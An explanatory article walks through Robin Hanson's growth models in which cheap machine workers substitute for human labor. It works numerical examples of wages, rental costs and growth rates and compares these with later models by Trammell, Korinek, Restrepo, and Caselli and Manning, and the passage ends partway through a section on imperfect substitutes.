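# Growth models in which cheap machine intelligence substitutes for human labor

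## The question the models answer and the economics needed to follow them

Growth models are sets of equations that economists use to trace how an economy's output changes as its workers, equipment and technology change. In the late 1990s Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, took the standard growth model and added the unusual assumption that computers eventually become cheap and capable enough to do most human jobs. His main paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, contains three versions of this model, each more detailed than the last. In the simplest, wages first rise with output and later fall with the price of computers, while the time the economy takes to double drops from 16 years to 18 months.

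The assumption that machines substitute for human labor fits poorly with experience. Wages have risen over two centuries as machines spread, and computers seem if anything to have increased the demand for skilled workers. Yet a machine that could do any job a person does should push the wage down to the cost of the machine, since no employer would pay a person more for the same work. David Ricardo recognized in 1821 that machines able to replace workers directly could have drastic effects on wages and population, and Wassily Leontief forecast in 1982 that machines would eventually replace most human labor. Computer scientists often cited the horse, which became more useful when people built better carriages and much less useful when they built cars.

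### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs to production are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can do the work of the other. In Hanson's model, machines both complement and substitute for human labor. Different jobs complement each other, because a well-designed product is worth more if someone also builds, ships and sells it well. Within any single job, a person and a machine are substitutes. A computer that takes over one job therefore competes with the people who used to do it and makes workers in the other jobs more valuable.

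The car industry shows both effects. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for general readers published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, Hanson recalls that machines did most of the assembly when mass-produced cars arrived in the 1920s. Cheap assembly made car design more important, and the wages of designers and machinists rose, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. Hanson pictures all tasks as a landscape, with the most distinctively human ones on high ground and a sea covering those that machines do best. As machines get cheaper, the sea rises, flooding some tasks and making those still dry more valuable. Average wages can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. So far the gain in value has been larger, but the theory doesn't guarantee that this will continue once machines do most tasks.

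Real machines are harder to sort into the two classes than the definitions suggest, as *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, acknowledges in a note. A spreadsheet replaces a bookkeeper's arithmetic but makes the bookkeeper's judgment more valuable, so its class depends on whether bookkeeping counts as one job or two. Economists building a formal model settle this by choosing where one job ends and the next begins. In the simplest version of his model, Hanson sorts machines by type. Ordinary computers help human workers, while machine workers, meaning computers able to do a human's job, replace them.

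Uploads, or brain emulations, appear throughout Hanson's writing as one kind of machine worker. An upload is a computer model of a particular human brain, made by recording the brain's small parts and their connections and simulating how each part responds to its inputs. If the copy is accurate enough, it behaves as the original brain would, even though its makers may understand little of how the whole works. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compares this to moving software to a new machine without understanding it. The growth model does not depend on uploads, because its equations include only what a machine worker costs and how much work it does. Software that engineers design from scratch would serve equally well. In the model, computers do the same tasks more cheaply each year until employing them in human jobs becomes profitable, with no set date on which someone invents machine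 intelligence.

### The papers and their dates

Hanson announced a first draft of *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* on a mailing list on 30 September 1998. The draft covered "uploads or AIs", and its abstract mentions one simple model. The abstract of the revised paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds two results, one on machines taking over jobs gradually and one on treating hardware, software and human skills as separate kinds of capital.

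Most of the revised paper's text was probably written before 2001, the date later writers usually give it (one online bibliography, for example, lists it as Hanson (2001)). Hanson's web page of essays, *The Economics of Science Fiction*, dates the retitled paper to October 1998 and prints the same abstract, and Hanson's curriculum vitae also gives the year as 1998. The paper has no date, but it carries a Berkeley address that Hanson gave up in 1999, and its reference list contains nothing newer than 1998. Anyone comparing its numbers with data should therefore treat them as late-1990s estimates. The curriculum vitae lists the paper as neither peer reviewed nor edited, which is a good reason to rework the algebra before relying on it.

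Two other texts by Hanson often appear beside the machine intelligence paper. Hanson first wrote *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* on 11 September 1998, but readers know it as the 2000 paper because he revised it in May and October of that year. In it, he fits growth curves to estimates of world output over two million years and infers that a future jump in growth could bring doubling times of weeks, but he does not model machine workers. In the 2008 essay, he combines that historical argument with the economics of machine workers and forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month. A third text, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), is easy to confuse with the machine intelligence paper because both are 1998 growth models, but it concerns the supply of and demand for investment capital.

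Sandberg's 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, covers about a dozen models of very rapid technological change. Most of them link the growth of knowledge to population, computing power or existing knowledge and, unlike Hanson's, have no labor market. The model most similar to Hanson's is a 1985 one by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. As Sandberg describes it, money spent on AI adds artificial members to the community of computer scientists, the larger community makes the price of computing fall faster, and the same money then buys more members. The size of the community goes to infinity after roughly 5 to 22 years, depending on the spending. Solomonoff's equations cover a single profession and contain no wage. Hanson's is the only model in the survey in which machine workers and people compete for pay across a whole economy.

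### Production functions, product shares and wages

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of labor, capital and technology in use. Output, written Y, means everything the economy produces in a year, whether people consume it or invest it. Hanson uses the form that economists call Cobb-Douglas, in which the inputs multiply each other and each carries a fixed exponent. With two inputs it reads

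Y = A × L^α × K^β

where L is labor, K is capital and A is the general level of technology. The exponents α and β are the product shares. Hanson's own version has a third input, ordinary computers M, with the exponent γ.

An economy with 100 workers, 100 units of capital, A equal to 1, and product shares of 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for capital produces 100 units of output. Doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^0.6, or 1.52. Doubling an input with a product share of only 0.02 would raise output by 1.4 percent. Because a large change in a minor input does little for the whole economy, Hanson looks to labor for a large effect. The IEEE Spectrum essay puts direct wages at about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and manufacturing at less than 10 percent of American output.

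The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Adding a 101st worker to the example raises output from 100 to about 100.6, so the marginal product of labor is about 0.6. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, it equals labor's product share times output per worker, αY/L, which here is 0.6 × 100/100 = 0.6. Under competition this is also the wage. Employers gain by hiring as long as the next worker adds more than the wage, so they compete for workers and bid the wage up until that gain is gone. The 100 workers then earn 60 of the 100 units of output and the owners of capital earn the other 40, which is why the two fractions are called product shares.

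These rules are enough to reproduce the puzzle. We assume, as in Hanson's simplest model, that labor is the number of people plus the number of machine workers, and we change the example in three ways.

| Change to the economy | Output | Wage | Human wages as part of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 100 people, 100 units of capital | 100 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Capital doubles | 132 | 0.79 | 60% |
| 100 machine workers join the 100 people | 152 | 0.45 | 30% |
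| Both changes together | 200 | 0.60 | 30% |

More capital raises the wage by almost a third, because capital complements labor. The machine workers cut the wage by about a quarter, even though they raise output by half. When both changes happen together, the wage stays the same, but people as a group receive half their former share of a larger total output. The wage depends on how fast the number of machine workers grows relative to everything that complements them. The number investors choose to build depends on their cost, which the example leaves out.

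### Returns to scale

The exact cancellation in the last row follows from constant returns to scale. Returns to scale describe how output changes when all the inputs that investment or population growth can increase grow together. If the product shares of these inputs sum to one, doubling the inputs doubles output, and returns are constant. If the shares sum to less than one, output less than doubles, and returns are diminishing.

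A common reason for diminishing returns is a fixed factor, an input such as land that no amount of investment can enlarge. Suppose land has a product share of 0.1 in the example and labor's share is reduced to 0.5. With 100 units of land, output is again 100 and the wage is 0.50. If 100 machine workers then double labor, and capital also doubles while land stays fixed, output rises to 187 and the wage falls to 0.47. Each further doubling of labor and capital lowers the wage by another 7 percent, halving it after ten doublings, unless better technology makes up the difference.

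Hanson assumes diminishing returns in every version of the model, partly because this rules out growth that accelerates forever and allows solutions with a steady growth rate. The assumption also affects how far to trust the forecast of falling wages. In a review of the later literature, revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically and shrink labor's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the kind of technical progress. If they are right, the forecast of faster growth is more robust than the forecast of falling wages.

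### Growth rates and doubling times

Hanson's growth rates are continuously compounded, meaning that growth is added to the total at every instant rather than once a year. Something growing at a continuous rate g is e^g times as large a year later, where e is about 2.718. The distinction hardly matters at low rates, since 4.3 percent continuous is 4.4 percent over a full year. But a continuous rate of 45 percent makes the economy 57 percent larger after a year. A reader who compounds 45 percent once a year will get a doubling time of a little over 22 months and wrongly conclude that the paper contains an error.

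The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate, which gives 16 years at 4.3 percent and about 18 months at 45 percent. Falling prices have a negative growth rate. A computer price that halves every two years has a continuous growth rate of −0.693/2, or about −35 percent a year, though the price actually falls 29 percent over twelve months.

Continuous rates also turn a Cobb-Douglas formula into a sum. The growth rate of output equals the growth rate of technology plus each input's growth rate times its product share. If technology grows at 1 percent, labor at 1 percent with a share of 0.6, and capital at 4 percent with a share of 0.4, output grows at 1 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 percent. The wage is a constant times output per worker, so it grows at output's rate minus labor's, or 3.2 − 1 = 2.2 percent. Hanson writes the growth rate of Y as ln′Y and solves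 most of the model by adding and subtracting such terms.

### Where better technology comes from

In an exogenous growth model, technical progress proceeds at a preset rate that nothing in the economy can alter. If A improves at 1 percent a year, it is 10.5 percent higher after a decade whether output has doubled or stood still. In an endogenous model, progress responds to the economy. A simple example is learning by doing, in which technology improves with everything the economy has produced so far. Suppose each doubling of this accumulated output raises A by 19 percent. An economy that doubles every 16 years then gets technical progress of about 1.1 percent a year. If machine workers cut the doubling time to 18 months, the same rule gives 11.6 percent a year, which raises growth further.

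Hanson used exogenous progress for most of the work and explained why within days of releasing the draft. Doug Bailey, a reader on the mailing list, had suggested that an endogenous model might suit artificial intelligence better. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) agreed that trying one would be interesting, but said that such models produce large changes in growth more easily and that economists agree less on how to build them. He had used exogenous growth "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications". In the revised paper, Hanson thanks Bailey and includes a short learning-by-doing variation, but the main estimates still use rates of progress that he fixed beforehand.

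## Writing down the economy and pricing a machine worker

The earlier example added 100 machine workers to 100 people. In Hanson's simplest model, investors instead decide how many to build by comparing the cost of a machine worker with what a person earns. The model starts from Solow-Swan, the textbook account of how saving and technical progress raise output, and adds two kinds of computer.

### Production

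Output comes from the equation

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

Y is output and A is the level of technology, as before. Labor L consists of H human workers and U machine workers. Ordinary computers, M, multiply labor instead of adding to it, so they make every worker, human or machine, more valuable. K is all other capital: factories, roads, improvements to land, education and training.

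U measures machine labor in units of the work one person does in a 2,000-hour year. A machine that runs all 8,760 hours of the year and does as much per hour as a person therefore counts as about 4.4 machine workers.

By the rule given earlier, the marginal products are αY/L for labor, βY/K for general capital and γY/M for ordinary computers. The paper has a misprint in the last of these, αY/M instead of γY/M. Using the misprinted formula with the paper's product shares gives about twelve times too many computers.

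Computers have a separate symbol, M, because their price has long fallen much faster than other prices. Software counts as M if its price falls as fast as that of hardware, and as K otherwise.

### Spending

People can consume output or turn it into capital:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

C is consumption. A prime marks the amount added per year, so K′ is the yearly addition to general capital. One unit of general capital costs one unit of output. One unit of computer capital costs P units, whether it becomes an ordinary computer or a machine worker. An economy that produces 100 units, consumes 80 and adds 12 to general capital has 8 left for computers. If P is 0.5, those 8 units buy 16 units of computer capital. If P has halved two years later, the same 8 units buy 32.

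Better computer technology enters the model only through this falling price, and all other progress enters through A. The price, A and the human population all follow preset paths. Using the same P for both kinds of computer is a strong simplification, because it assumes that the software that turns hardware into a worker is either free or included in the hardware price. A later version of the model treats software separately.

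### What the model leaves out

Hanson ignores several things a real investor would consider. In his model, capital never wears out. Factories can produce any amount of it instantly, and it starts work at once. Machines use no electricity and need no repairs. People work a fixed fraction of their time, and everyone knows future prices with certainty.

Ignoring wear introduces little error. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, compared new and resale prices from 1990 to 2001 for 1,170 models of personal computer. After accounting for obsolescence and the falling price of new machines, they found that age alone reduced a computer's value by only about 3 percent a year. Obsolescence reduced it by another 8 percent a year, largely because new software ran badly on old hardware. A machine worker would lose value in the same way if its job came to require software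 it could not run.

Instant production is less realistic. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a chip-industry newsletter article from April 2026, reported that rental prices for the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, rose 40 percent amid a surge in demand. In the model, factories would immediately build more chips until the rent fell back to cost.

The assumption of fixed working hours may matter less. When Hanson lets people choose between work and leisure, the fraction of their time they spend working stays constant as long as the ratio of output to wages does. They work less once wages become negligible.

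### Why the shares sum to less than one

The paper's shares are 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for general capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers, which sum to 0.77. Barnett (2025) explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* why a sum below one is reasonable. A second Earth with the same workers, machines and land would double output, so the shares of all inputs should sum to one. Land is fixed, so its contribution is a constant that can be absorbed into A. If land's share is c, the other shares sum to 1 − c.

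On this reading, the owners of a fixed factor in Hanson's model would receive the 23 percent of output left after every other input has earned its marginal product. Hanson names no fixed factor and treats the three shares as the least that each input could receive.

The endless acceleration that Hanson wanted to rule out becomes possible once investors can build workers as well as tools. Suppose output is growing at 4 percent, all inputs grow as fast as output, and technology adds 1 percentage point a year. If the inputs' shares sum to one, the inputs contribute 4 points and technology 1, so output growth rises to 5 percent. Input growth then rises to 5 percent, which raises output growth to 6, and so on without end. If the shares sum to 0.8, the inputs contribute only 3.2 points at first, so output growth rises to 4.2 percent, then to 4.36, and eventually settles at 5.

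In *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), an earlier edition of the review discussed above, Trammell and Korinek rebuild the model with land as an explicit input. They note that without land, solving for the steady growth rate would mean dividing by zero.

### Why the interest rate stays constant

The interest rate I is the yearly return investors demand. They demand it partly because they are impatient and partly because they expect to be richer later, when an extra unit of consumption will mean less to them. In the model, I is constant whenever output grows at a steady rate. For example, under the logarithmic utility function Hanson offers, I equals the rate of impatience plus the growth rate of consumption.

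The interest rate I can differ before and after machine workers arrive. With impatience of 1 percent a year, growth of 4.3 percent implies an interest rate of 5.3 percent, and growth of 45 percent implies one of 46 percent. A year-by-year simulation of the transition therefore has to let I rise. Trammell and Korinek instead assume that people save a constant fraction of output, which is easier to simulate. On a steady growth path, general capital then grows at the same rate as output, so its return βY/K is constant too.

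### What a computer must earn

General capital is the simple case because its price never changes. An investor who builds a unit can recover the full cost later, so the only gain is what the unit earns in the meantime. Investors keep building until that return falls to the interest rate I, which gives βY/K = I. At 5 percent interest, a factory that cost 100,000 dollars must earn 5,000 dollars a year.

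A computer must earn more, because a buyer who waits will pay less. Suppose an investor can buy a computer today at price P or buy the same computer after a short delay of Δt years. Waiting saves the interest on the purchase money, I × P × Δt. It also saves the fall in price, g × P × Δt, where g is the continuous rate at which the price falls. The investor gives up whatever the computer would have earned during the delay. The two choices are equally good when the lost earnings equal the savings, and dividing by Δt gives the earnings required per year:

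rental cost = (I + g) × P

Hanson writes this as Y_M = (I − ln′P)P, where Y_M is the marginal product of ordinary computers. The two forms agree because ln′P, the growth rate of the price, equals −g. The calculation needs only how fast buyers expect the price to fall, and in this model their expectations are always correct.

Economists use the same formula for other equipment and call the result the user cost. Geske and colleagues include depreciation at a rate δ, which makes the formula (I + g + δ)P. They also warn that computer prices fall too fast for it to be a good approximation over a whole year. Diewert (2005), in *Issues in the Measurement of Capital Services, Depreciation, Asset Price Changes*, gives an exact yearly version, which is the purchase price plus a year's interest, minus the machine's value at the end of the year. The reasoning behind it goes back to the nineteenth-century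 economist Léon Walras.

For a 100,000-dollar computer, with interest at 5 percent and a price that halves every two years, Diewert's yearly version gives about 34,400 dollars and the continuous formula gives 39,700. The continuous figure is the annual rate at which the computer must earn on the first day, and that rate falls with the price during the year. A spreadsheet with yearly steps should therefore use Diewert's version.

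### The switch point

A machine worker costs the same P as an ordinary computer, so it too must earn (I + g)P a year. What it can earn is the wage, which is αY/H as long as all workers are human. While the wage is below the rental cost, investors build no machine workers, even if engineers know how to make them. The switch point comes when

αY/H = (I + g) × P

Trammell and Korinek explain that only the machines' price relative to the wage has to change at that moment, while the machines' ability to replace people can stay the same.

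Suppose a job pays 50,000 dollars a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the price of a machine halves every two years, so that g is 0.347. The annual rental cost of the machine is 0.397 times its price. A machine takes over the job once its price falls below 50,000/0.397, or about 126,000 dollars. At that price, the annual rental cost consists of 6,300 dollars of interest and 43,700 dollars of depreciation.

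The employer does better to wait until the price falls to the threshold of 126,000 dollars, even though a machine that saved 50,000 dollars a year forever would be worth a million dollars at 5 percent interest. Suppose the price is now 500,000 dollars. Waiting two years means paying two more years of wages, which cost about 95,000 dollars in today's money, but the machine then costs 250,000 dollars, or 226,000 in today's money. The saving of 274,000 dollars is almost three times the cost of waiting. This comparison doesn't depend on reselling the machine, which is useful because Geske and colleagues found that a personal computer lost about a fifth of its value the moment someone bought it.

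The threshold is lower when the price falls faster, because waiting saves more. The last column of this table assumes that a machine worker costs 10 million dollars today, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the 50,000-dollar wage grows by 2 percent a year until the switch.

| Machine price halves every | Threshold at 5% interest | Threshold at 10% interest | Years until the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
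| Never (constant price) | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 115 |
| 5 years | $265,000 | $210,000 | 23 |
| 2 years | $126,000 | $112,000 | 12 |
| 1 year | $67,000 | $63,000 | 7 |

When prices fall faster, the threshold at which employers buy is lower, but a price that starts far above it still gets there sooner. If the price starts close to the threshold, a faster fall can delay the purchase. If a machine worker costs 200,000 dollars, employers who expect the price to halve every five years will buy at once, while those who expect it to halve every two years will wait a little over a year.

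The top row shows that the switch doesn't require falling prices. The later edition of the review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), makes the general point that if machines that can do all work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

Once investors are building both kinds of computer, each kind must earn the same return, so αY/L = γY/M. The ratio of ordinary computers to workers is then γ/α, which is 0.08 with Hanson's shares. In a correct simulation, the switch should therefore come when the economy has 8 units of ordinary computers for every 100 people. After that, if the human workforce is constant, 25 of every 27 new units of computer capital are machine workers.

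The argument assumes that whoever pays for a machine worker can collect what it earns. Hanson suggests that investors could either own the machines directly or let them be autonomous and repay the cost of their creation as a debt.

### Which cost sets the wage

After the switch, a person can earn no more than the yearly rent on a machine worker's hardware, and the wage follows that rent. In the example, the limit is the 50,000-dollar rent, not the 126,000-dollar purchase price.

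Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in *We Won't be Missed*, which models an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce human work, which is what that computing power could earn in its best other use. In Hanson's model, the other use is as an ordinary computer, which earns (I + g)P.

If a machine worker also uses e dollars of electricity a year, the wage after the switch is (I + g)P + e. Electricity is currently a small part of the cost. The research group Epoch AI models a large American AI data center that costs 8.5 million dollars a year per megawatt of computing equipment. The model's electricity price, utilization rate and allowance for cooling and other overheads imply that electricity accounts for about 590,000 dollars of that, or 7 percent. If electricity made up the same fraction of the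 50,000 dollars in the example, it would cost 3,500 dollars a year and lower the threshold from 126,000 to about 117,000 dollars.

Electricity could matter more later. If the hardware rent halved every two years while the electricity bill stayed the same, the bill would exceed the rent after about seven and a half years, and the wage could never fall below 3,500 dollars. But the bill may also fall. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, which cuts the energy needed for a given computation by 29 percent. A price that halves every two years also falls 29 percent a year, so at that pace both parts of a new machine's cost would fall at about the same rate.

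Efficiency cannot improve forever, and Barnett expects the energy needs of machines to set the minimum wage in the long run. In an economy of human workers, a wage too low to live on eventually reduces the number of workers, which pushes the wage back up. Machine workers remove that protection, because the supply of labor no longer depends on whether people can afford food.

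## Working out what happens to wages

As long as all workers are human, the wage is the marginal product of labor, αY/H, so wage growth equals output growth minus population growth. Hanson assumes the human population grows 1.5 percent a year and finds that output grows 4.3 percent. Wages therefore rise 2.8 percent a year and double about every 25 years. Cheaper ordinary computers contribute to the rise because they raise output per person.

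Once investors are building machine workers, the wage equals their rental cost, (I + g)P. If the interest rate I and the rate of price decline g are constant, the wage falls in proportion to the computer price P, halving every two years. After ten years it is 1/32, or about 3 percent, of what it was when investors began building machine workers. A century of growth at 2.8 percent multiplies wages by about 17, and this decline would erase that gain in eight years.

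The product shares, population growth and the growth of general technology do not affect how fast wages fall. A reader who doubts Hanson's shares can change them without changing the wage forecast, as long as they still sum to less than one and the interest rate is constant. The forecast depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If prices halved every five years, the wage would still be at 25 percent of its starting level after ten years.

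The wage peaks at the switch point and then starts to fall. It doesn't drop suddenly, because αY/H and (I + g)P are equal there. This smooth turn depends on price being the last obstacle to employing machines. Restrepo also considers the case in which computing power is already plentiful but the software is missing. When software arrives that can do the last of a worker's tasks, the wage drops at once to the cost of the computing power that replaces the worker.

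### How a rise in interest rates delays the fall

Hanson notes that wages fall with computer prices "unless interest rates rise very rapidly". Some rise is likely, because the interest rate depends on growth. In the earlier example, the interest rate rises from 5.3 percent before the switch to 46 percent after it, which raises the annual rental cost of a machine worker from 40 percent of its price to 81 percent.

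That doubling offsets one halving of the computer price, or two years of decline. If the interest rate finishes rising within ten years of the switch, the wage ten years after the switch is 6 percent of its starting level instead of 3 percent. While the rate is still rising, the wage could stay level or increase for a time. After the rate settles, the wage again halves every two years.

### The growth of the machine workforce

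The same equation gives the size of the workforce. After the switch, αY/L = (I + g)P, which rearranges to

L = αY / ((I + g)P)

With I and g constant, L grows at the growth rate of output plus g. With Hanson's numbers, that is 45 + 35, or about 80 percent a year, so the workforce doubles about every ten months. Since the human population grows only 1.5 percent a year, machines account for almost all the increase and outnumber people within eleven months.

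The table below applies these rates to a wage of 50,000 dollars at the switch. It assumes that output growth jumps to 45 percent immediately and that the interest rate stays constant, so it shows the long-run pattern better than it shows the first months.

| Years after the switch | Wage | Total output (100 at the switch) | Output per worker, human or machine | Machine workers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
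| 0 | $50,000 | 100 | $200,000 | 0 |
| 2 | $25,000 | 246 | $100,000 | 4 |
| 5 | $8,800 | 950 | $35,000 | 49 |
| 10 | $1,600 | 9,000 | $6,300 | 2,500 |

Labor's share is fixed at a quarter of output, so output per worker falls as fast as the wage. If the economy consumes a constant fraction of what it produces, consumption per worker falls at the same rate. Hanson calls this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until wages barely cover the cost of living. For machine workers, the equivalent is the rent on their hardware, which keeps falling, and factories can build new workers as fast as investors order them.

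Each machine's earnings fall along with human wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves this for an economy with the same kind of production function, in which AI capital is a perfect substitute for labor. Adding more AI capital lowers the marginal product of both. Investors in Hanson's model keep building machines because each new one also costs less than the last, so the lower earnings still repay the investment.

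A wage of $1,600 a year is below what most people need to live, and Hanson accepts that wages could fall below human subsistence. But output per person rises about 78-fold over the same ten years, so people who own a constant fraction of all capital could become very rich.

### Testing the model with constant returns

Hanson's shares sum to 0.77, so returns to scale are diminishing, which might be why wages collapse. Dividing each share by 0.77 tests this. The shares become 0.325 for labor, 0.649 for general capital and 0.026 for ordinary computers, which sum to one, so returns to scale are constant.

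After the switch, both labor and ordinary computers earn the wage w, and general capital earns I. The amount of each input per unit of output is then its share divided by what it earns: L/Y = α/w, K/Y = β/I and M/Y = γ/w. Dividing the production function by Y and inserting these ratios gives

1 = constant × A × w^−(α+γ) × I^−β

In growth rates this becomes

g_A = (α + γ) × g_w + β × g_I

where g_A, g_w and g_I are the growth rates of general technology, the wage and the interest rate. An interest rate that goes from 5 to 5.5 percent has grown by about 10 percent.

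If the interest rate were constant, g_I would be zero and the wage would fall at rate g, making the right side of the equation negative. But the left side is positive, so the interest rate has to keep rising. This contradiction does not arise with diminishing returns, because the equation then has an extra term for the growth of output.

As the interest rate climbs, g becomes a negligible part of the rental cost (I + g)P. The wage then grows at the growth rate of the interest rate minus the rate at which P falls, so g_I = g_w + g. Substituting this into the equation, and using the fact that the shares sum to one, gives the long-run result:

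g_w = g_A − βg

With the rescaled shares and Hanson's rates, wage growth is 1 − 0.649 × 34.7, or about −22 percent a year, so wages halve in a little over three years instead of two.

The wage decline takes a long time to slow to that pace. If the interest rate is 5.3 percent at the switch, the wage at first falls by 32 percent a year, because interest is still a small part of the rental cost. Ten years later, the interest rate has reached 31 percent and the wage has fallen to about 5 percent of its starting level. So constant returns make little difference to the wage forecast for the first decade.

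Repeating the calculation with a constant computer price shows which assumption matters more. The table gives annual wage growth once machine workers are in use and the economy has settled into its long-run pattern.

| Returns to scale | Computer price halves every two years | Computer price is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (shares sum to 0.77) | −35% | 0% |
| Constant (shares sum to one) | −22% | +1% |

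The falling price of machine workers causes most of the collapse in wages. Diminishing returns make the collapse worse, and when the price is constant, they turn slow wage growth into stagnation.

Cheaper machines lower wages by reducing the amount of general capital, such as factories and roads, per worker. In the long run, investors keep the money value of machine workers in a fixed proportion to that of general capital. As machines get cheaper each year, the same money buys more of them, so the number of workers grows faster than general capital and each worker produces less.

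### Trammell and Korinek's conditions

Trammell and Korinek derive the same long-run formula from a different model, which was inspired by Hanson's and appears in the 2025 revision of their review. In it, investors use capital either as equipment or as robots that replace workers. The model has no land, and returns are constant. Wages fall if general technology improves more slowly than the equipment share times the growth rate of robot productivity. Since a more productive robot has the same effect as a cheaper one, this is the condition g_A < βg.

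The agreement is useful evidence because the two models treat a machine's loss of value differently. In Trammell and Korinek's equation, better robot technology also improves the robots already in use, so owners don't lose money by buying early. In Hanson's model, old machines lose value when new ones get cheaper. Under constant returns, this difference disappears in the long run, when interest makes up nearly all of the rental cost.

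The condition for falling wages is easy to meet. With an equipment share of 0.65 and general technology growing at 1 percent a year, wages drop if computer prices fall by more than about 1.5 percent a year. If prices halve every two years, general technology would have to improve by more than 22 percent a year to keep wages from falling.

A related example in the same review has two sectors, one where robots work alone and one where people work with equipment. When robots become more productive, investors move capital out of the equipment that people use, and the wage falls unless technology in the human sector improves fast enough to compensate. If equipment has a share of 0.4 in that sector and robots improve by 10 percent a year, the technology that makes people more productive has to improve by 6.7 percent a year to keep the wage from falling. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress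 in robots labor-depleting.

In models where land is not a factor of production, other kinds of progress do no lasting harm to wages. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. Wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough capital to equip the newcomers.

Wages do worse when land is a fixed factor. If machines substitute perfectly for labor and progress makes all inputs equally more productive, the wage stagnates in the long run at a level that depends on the return savers demand. If progress makes only capital more productive, the wage falls.

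In the model with land in Trammell and Korinek's earlier edition, whether wages fall as growth speeds up depends on what technology improves. If it makes both equipment and robots more productive, the wage falls to zero. If it improves only equipment, output growth still speeds up after the switch, but the wage stagnates. The number of robots then grows only as fast as output, so output per worker stops falling. With shares of 0.5 for equipment and 0.25 for labor, for example, growth doubles with no change in the wage.

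A stagnant wage could later fall. In a model by Korinek and Stiglitz, land limits production more strictly than in Hanson's model, and other inputs are poor substitutes for it. The wage stagnates for a while even though robots get no cheaper. Eventually landowners receive almost all output and the wage falls to zero.

Wages can also drop sharply even if machine prices never fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study an economy in which one unit of capital can do one person's work in any automated task. Tasks are automated gradually, and people and capital become interchangeable once all tasks are automated. With their starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5 when automation is complete. If production also needs a fixed factor such as minerals, the wage eventually falls to the return that savers require, which is 0.14 with their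 discount and depreciation rates. Wages fall because automation removes the large premium that people earned, over the cost of a unit of capital, for doing tasks that machines could not.

### Why other models predict rising wages

Caselli and Manning (2019) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Robot Arithmetic*. They find that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and that it raises average wages if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. Data support that condition. It also holds in Hanson's model, where computers get cheaper every year, so the disagreement must come from other assumptions.

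The discussion-paper version, Caselli and Manning (2017), lists three main assumptions: constant returns to scale, a constant interest rate and perfect competition. The proof is short for an economy with one good and one kind of worker. Under constant returns, workers receive whatever output is left after paying for other inputs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units with 400 units of capital that never wears out, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Owners of capital receive 40 and workers receive 60. An invention then raises output by 5 units with the same inputs. If the interest rate stays at 10 percent, owners of capital still receive 40, so workers receive all 5 extra units. If investors add capital later, they receive only the cost of that capital, which doesn't reduce what workers receive.

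If the invention raises the interest rate, owners of capital take part of the gain. At 11 percent they receive 4 of the extra units. At 12 percent they receive 8 more units than before, and workers lose 3.

The economist Herbert Simon published a version of this result in a 1965 book, according to Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019). In Simon's model, labor is the only fixed factor. An invention can lower wages only if it requires much more capital per unit of output, which makes capital scarce and raises the interest rate. Machine workers are such an invention, because they substitute capital for labor. In a comment under the article, Ben Moll describes a project with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo in which the result no longer holds, because they assume that savers supply more capital only at a higher return.

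Hanson's model keeps perfect competition but drops the other two assumptions. It has diminishing returns, and its interest rate, though constant during steady growth, is higher after the switch than before. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would raise the interest rate, because they compare economies that have stopped growing. In Hanson's model, growth speeds up, which raises the interest rate.

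In both Simon's economy and Caselli and Manning's, wages are protected because investment cannot increase the supply of labor. Machine workers also remove this protection. Caselli and Manning acknowledge this exception, writing that if robots identical to people become possible, wages fall to zero in the long run, and so do all prices if competition is perfect. They call this outcome total abundance and add that their method, which compares only end points, cannot show how an economy would get there.

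Restrepo gives another reason for optimism, arguing that total wages cannot end up below their old level. Suppose a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced goods as people did before. Under constant returns, they would earn their old wages there. A competitive economy already arranges production to maximize output, so the workers must be contributing at least that much where they are.

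The argument requires that workers can produce without renting anything that machines also use. Restrepo's economy makes output from computing power and labor alone, so the zone needs no other inputs. In the constant-returns version of Hanson's model, people in the zone would need factories and tools and would pay the rising interest rate for them, so their earnings would fall even though investors can build as much general capital as they like. Restrepo says the logic also fails if workers need other finite resources, but expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

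### Imperfect substitutes

Every fall in wages in Hanson's model also depends on the assumption that machine workers and people are perfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. An elasticity of 2 means that when machine workers become 1 percent cheaper relative to people, employers raise the ratio of machine workers to people by 2 percent. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity.

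A small change to Hanson's model shows why a finite elasticity matters. In place of L = H + U, let

L = (H^ρ + U^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/ε

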